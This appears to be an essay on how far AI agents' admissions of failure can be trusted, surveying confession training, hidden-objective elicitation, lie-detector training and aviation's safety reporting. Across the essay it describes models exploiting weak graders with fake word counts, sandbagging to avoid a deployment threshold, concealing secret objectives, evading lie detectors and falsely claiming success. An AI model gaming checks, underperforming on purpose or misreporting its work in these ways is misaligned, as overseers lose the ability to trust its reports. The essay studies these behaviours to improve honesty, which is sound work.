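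How sorry an agent sounds is no guide to the value of its admission. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, a user quotes an agent that had wiped his personal folders and professed "infinite shame, regret, and guilt". The useful parts of the message were the agent's statement that the deletion had bypassed the Recycle Bin and its advice to turn the computer off at once, before Windows wrote over the lost files.

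Nobody seems to have measured how much more often agents' admissions are true when they are volunteered and specific than when users extract them. The experiments on people and chat models suggest that the difference could be large, because accusations raise the rate of false admissions and a volunteered report doesn't follow an accusation. The agent's report that three tests fail is credible by this standard, because the agent volunteered it and the developer can check the number.

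## Training and instructing agents to admit failure

A request for a report after every task puts less pressure on an agent than an accusation does, so it should produce fewer false admissions. OpenAI has built a training method around such requests. Other researchers have trained models to admit small mistakes, or have just told them what a report must contain.

### A separate reward for honesty

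OpenAI calls its method confession training. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe how it extends ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The model attempts a task, and a grader scores the answer as usual.
2. A further message asks the model for a confession. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, states whether its answer met each one and why, and notes any doubts or judgement calls.
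3. Another language model, the judge, scores the confession for honesty and nothing else.
4. Neither score affects the other.

A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets more for admitting it. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

Ordinary training penalizes a failed answer as a whole, including any admission it contains. Scoring the confession separately avoids this. The model also has to write a confession every time, so the judge always has one to score. Without that requirement, a model could stop writing admissions, and training would then have none to reward.

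### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

A model that learns to fool the grader might learn to fool the judge too. Barak and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that admitting the truth is usually easier than inventing a convincing denial.

In their example, a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick. Afterwards, the model can admit the trick or deny it. Even if a denial fools the judge half the time, admitting it earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests.

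The table shows this calculation, assuming that the judge accepts 90% of honest confessions and that success with the grader or the judge earns one point.

| What the model does | Average reward for the answer | Average reward for the confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task and reports truthfully | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

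If admitting the trick cancelled the reward for the answer, the last total would fall to 0.9 and denying the trick would earn more, so the scores have to be separate. Even with separate scores, cheating still earns the most reward, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it.

They tested the argument by deliberately using a weak model both to grade answers and to judge confessions. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, but the weak model was bad at counting, and the model in training learned to exploit this. When a user asked for a chef's letter describing a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words, it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real count. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures, but the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted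 nearly all of them. In the chef example, it reported that it had described the sport as requested but had missed the word counts. Its confessions were also highly accurate when it had met the word counts, so it wasn't just admitting failure every time.

The argument is weaker when the model reports no fault. An admission gives the judge one specific thing to check, but as one critic of the method pointed out, checking "I met every objective" is as hard as grading the answer. A model that could predict which faults the judge would miss would lose nothing by leaving them out. The critic expects confession training to help while models are bad at predicting this, but not to help much with far more capable models.

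### What changed after training

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after an improved version of the training. The tests differed from the training tasks, and each test looked for a particular kind of bad behaviour. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because most of its confessions were already correct. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to admit that it had therefore failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. The admission rate rose and the false-admission rate hardly changed, so both admissions and denials became better evidence of how the model had behaved.

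The results varied between tests, and on one of them the model seemed to get worse. That test warned the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, much like the test in which o3 sometimes underperformed on purpose. After training, the model made fewer full confessions. The researchers read the incomplete ones and found that the model had mostly admitted to submitting wrong answers, but had not explicitly given the threshold as its reason. Such an admission may be enough for a developer who only needs to know that three tests fail, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with more work would also need to know that it had failed on purpose.

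The trained model was also more likely to miss a failure when it had been confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. This makes sense, since a model that cheated can describe the trick it used, but a confused one may not detect that it failed.

The fixed format has a similar weakness, because a model may answer the questions on the form honestly and still leave out something nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI also tested how well a monitor could tell what had influenced a model's answer. In many of these tests, a monitor that read the model's confession did worse than one that read the reasoning the model had written before answering, although confessions sometimes helped. The tests were mostly about the influence of hints and biases, not wrongdoing, so confessions may be more useful than these results indicate.

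### From wrong answers to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a much simpler method. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. In half, the model answered correctly and, when asked, confirmed that its answer was true. In the other half, it gave a false answer and then admitted that it was false.

They then gave the trained model long tasks unrelated to school questions, along with an objective and orders to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to organize a day trip while permanently sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

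The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and when it had no hidden objective, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. An admission from the trained model therefore has a likelihood ratio of roughly 100 or more. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

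In one variation of the experiment, the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, so that it saw the false answers but did not learn to give them. The model then revealed no details of its hidden objectives, so learning to admit someone else's errors apparently isn't enough to make a model disclose its own.

The other variation used very hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to correctly call that answer false removed most of the benefit, while training it to call the answer true, as it seemed to believe, restored much of it. This suggests the method teaches sincerity rather than accuracy, so it would probably not make an agent better at finding its own faults.

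The experiment is also less like a real agent's report than a reader might assume from the numbers. The secret objectives came from the model's instructions, and a model might find it harder to describe an objective it had picked up in training. An admission showed only that the model had received such an objective, not that it had carried it out. The model achieved its objective in between 45% and 100% of runs, and the training did not lower its success rate. To confess, the model also had to disobey the order to keep quiet, so some of its candour may come from the training having made it less obedient in general. When a user's instructions conflicted with the system's, it followed the system's 61% of the time, down from 72%.

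In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the model trained to give false answers makes more factual mistakes on questions like those it was trained on. Honesty training helps some models more than others. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), training that encouraged disclosure improved one Qwen model's ability to classify its own answers as truthful or deceptive, but not another's.

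### More honest or more thorough?

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has run similar experiments, accepts that a model can learn to tell the truth where it would have lied, and that this carries over to new situations. In his group's experiments, such training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test, three of which used models that had been deliberately taught to lie. But he thinks the training works only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have been dishonest. Li and colleagues' experiment supports this view, since training on admissions alone failed.

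Marks doubts that confession training had much dishonesty to correct. OpenAI's model confessed quite well without it. OpenAI's researchers examined faulty confessions from before and after the training and found no deliberate omissions. Marks's best guess is that the training made confessions more thorough, not more honest.

The OpenAI researchers replied that the model had probably not just learned to please one judge, because the judge in the tests had different instructions from the one in training. They agreed that greater thoroughness might explain the improvement, but did not rule out greater honesty. They added that on some tests the model also confessed slightly more often to things it had not done. A model that becomes more thorough by reporting more of everything will also make false admissions more often.

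Marks and OpenAI's researchers also disagree about the word-count experiment, which had no comparison run without confession training. Marks suspects the model might have become better at admitting the trick without that training, because he has not seen models become more secretive about cheating as they learn to cheat. OpenAI's researchers expect the model's confessions would not have improved.

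A more thorough confession could still help the developer, for example by mentioning that no test covers one of her tables. It would help much less if her agent were hiding something. To test whether training can stop an agent from hiding its faults, researchers need a model that lies about them without that training.

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in the scoring of its answers, such as higher scores for unnecessary population figures, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the model answers, so they cannot affect the answer. When switched on afterwards, the weights make the model review what it has just written. None of the training examples for these reviews involved the invented biases, but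 the reviews often described them correctly, so they seem to have drawn on what the model had already learned.

The researchers compared the reviewer with the same model before this training and with an ordinary Llama that only read the answers. The likelihood ratios follow from their figures.

| Reviewer | Bad answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a clean verdict |
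|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, without the extra training | 0% | 0% | None given | 1.0 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% | 27 | 1.8 |
| Trained reviewer | 96.6% | 4.7% | 21 | 28 |

A flag from the trained reviewer is slightly weaker evidence than one from the ordinary Llama, because the trained reviewer raises more false alarms. Training mainly improved the clean verdicts, which went from nearly uninformative to very informative.

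The figures come from the best of several prompts and a single training run, so they may be too favorable. Marks's group had tried to get the same effect by training a model to write only the truth between special markers, but the model told the same lies there, and making it more honest in general worked at least as well. Cooney and colleagues warn that many models trained to lie may not believe the opposite of what they say, which makes it hard to interpret both successes and failures at catching lies in such experiments.

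### A report with four fields

Most people who use agents cannot retrain them, but they can change the instructions. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for instance because an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. They then showed six models the user's request and the error.

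The default instructions asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The "transparency" instructions also told the model to disclose what went wrong and not to claim anything it had not observed. The "contract" instructions required a report with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table shows how often the models claimed success without evidence.

| Model | Default | Transparency | Four fields |
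|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The share of useful replies also rose, from 74.9% by default to 98.8% with four fields, so the models did not become honest by refusing to help.

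The default figure of 22.8% overstates how often these models would hide an obvious failure in ordinary use, because many of the prompts put pressure on the model. Among the first three models tested (Claude, GPT and Nemotron), false success reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and was also common when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. It was close to zero with neutral prompts, which fits Sethi and colleagues' finding that Gemini never misled users about explicit errors.

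The tool failed in every task, so a program that always replied "the tool failed, please try again" would never have falsely claimed success. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need matching tasks with working tools to test whether the stricter instructions make models deny real successes. Without those tasks, the experiment shows that admissions became more common but not whether they became more or less credible.

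The four-field report changes the wording, the rules and the layout at once, so the experiment cannot show which change helped. The people who scored the replies could also often recognize the format. Regardless of these results, the evidence field is useful because it gives the reader something to check. In a report on the database migration, the evidence might be the log of the 40 tests, and the limitation might be that none of them covers the invoices table.

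### Credibility from the judge

Confession training removes the penalty for an admission and adds a reward, so a confession is no longer against the model's interest. The developer may still have good reason to believe it, as she would in the earlier arithmetic when accurate reports were rewarded, but that reason has to come from the judge's accuracy.

Suppose an agent reports whatever it expects to score best, and thinks there is a probability x that its work failed. The judge accepts a true admission with probability v and a false one with probability m. It accepts a true report of success with probability c and a false one with probability e. If each accepted report earns one point, an admission earns xv + (1 − x)m on average, and a report of success earns xe + (1 − x)c. As long as v is greater than e, admitting failure pays better when:

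x / (1 − x) > (c − m) / (v − e)

The table applies this to three invented judges.

| Judge | True admissions accepted (v) | False admissions accepted (m) | True success reports accepted (c) | False success reports accepted (e) | Admitting pays if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Accepts almost any admission | 95% | 90% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
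| Accepts almost any success report | 95% | 5% | 95% | 90% | 95% |

If the judge accepts almost any admission, an agent that is 90% sure its work is right still does better by reporting failure. If its estimates are accurate, nine in ten of those reports will be false. If the judge accepts almost any report of success, admissions will be rare and nearly always true, but the developer will learn little from a report of success. The developer cannot tell from the wording of an admission which kind of judge the agent was trained with.

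OpenAI's judge does not need the correct answers, so the company can use it in all kinds of training tasks. But the judge then has to check whether a confession is true without those answers. In the word-count experiment, even a weak judge could do this once the model's confession identified the fault.

The judge also has to stay accurate while a model learns to satisfy it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models with a reward for truthful answers, a penalty for lies that a lie detector caught, and the highest reward for lies it missed. Some models became honest, but others learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Models were more likely to become honest if the detector caught more lies or training kept them closer to their starting point.

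Even a judge that does well on familiar tasks may do badly on others. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize lies told by other models, but on unfamiliar kinds of lies the trained detectors were barely better than models that had only been given instructions. A developer therefore could not infer much about a judge's accuracy on database migrations from its good record on word counts.

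### Immunity for people who report their own errors

For half a century, US aviation has rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the idea to a crash in December 1974. The crew of a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

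The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can punish pilots, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA has no part in enforcement. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an earlier NASA document, explains that after an accident, the "potentially staggering consequences" of admitting an error often keep investigators from learning the facts.

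Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA may not use them to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection covers only inadvertent violations and excludes crimes, accidents and people with another violation in the previous five years.

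A pilot who files a report under these rules usually has more to gain than to lose, so the report is not a statement against interest. But the pilot has little reason to invent a violation, because immunity helps only someone who might otherwise be punished. The scheme is therefore less likely to encourage false confessions than a reward for every confession would be. It does give a pilot who broke a rule on purpose a reason to call it a mistake, which makes the pilot's explanation less credible than the admission itself. The FAA acknowledges that some people may file reports to reduce their own blame, but thinks this is becoming the exception.

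NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also has no judge that rewards accuracy. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and sincere reporters can be wrong. The FAA says that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

Aviation authorities therefore use the reports mainly as leads. Analysts screen each report and, if it describes a serious hazard, alert whoever can investigate it. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The reports have also contributed to lasting changes, including the rule limiting cockpit distractions during critical parts of a flight.

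The FAA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is or whether it is growing, because many incidents go unreported and some people report more readily than others. Counts of agents' admissions have the same weakness. If a company retrains its agents and they admit twice as many failures the next month, the count alone cannot show whether they are failing more often or admitting a larger share of their failures.
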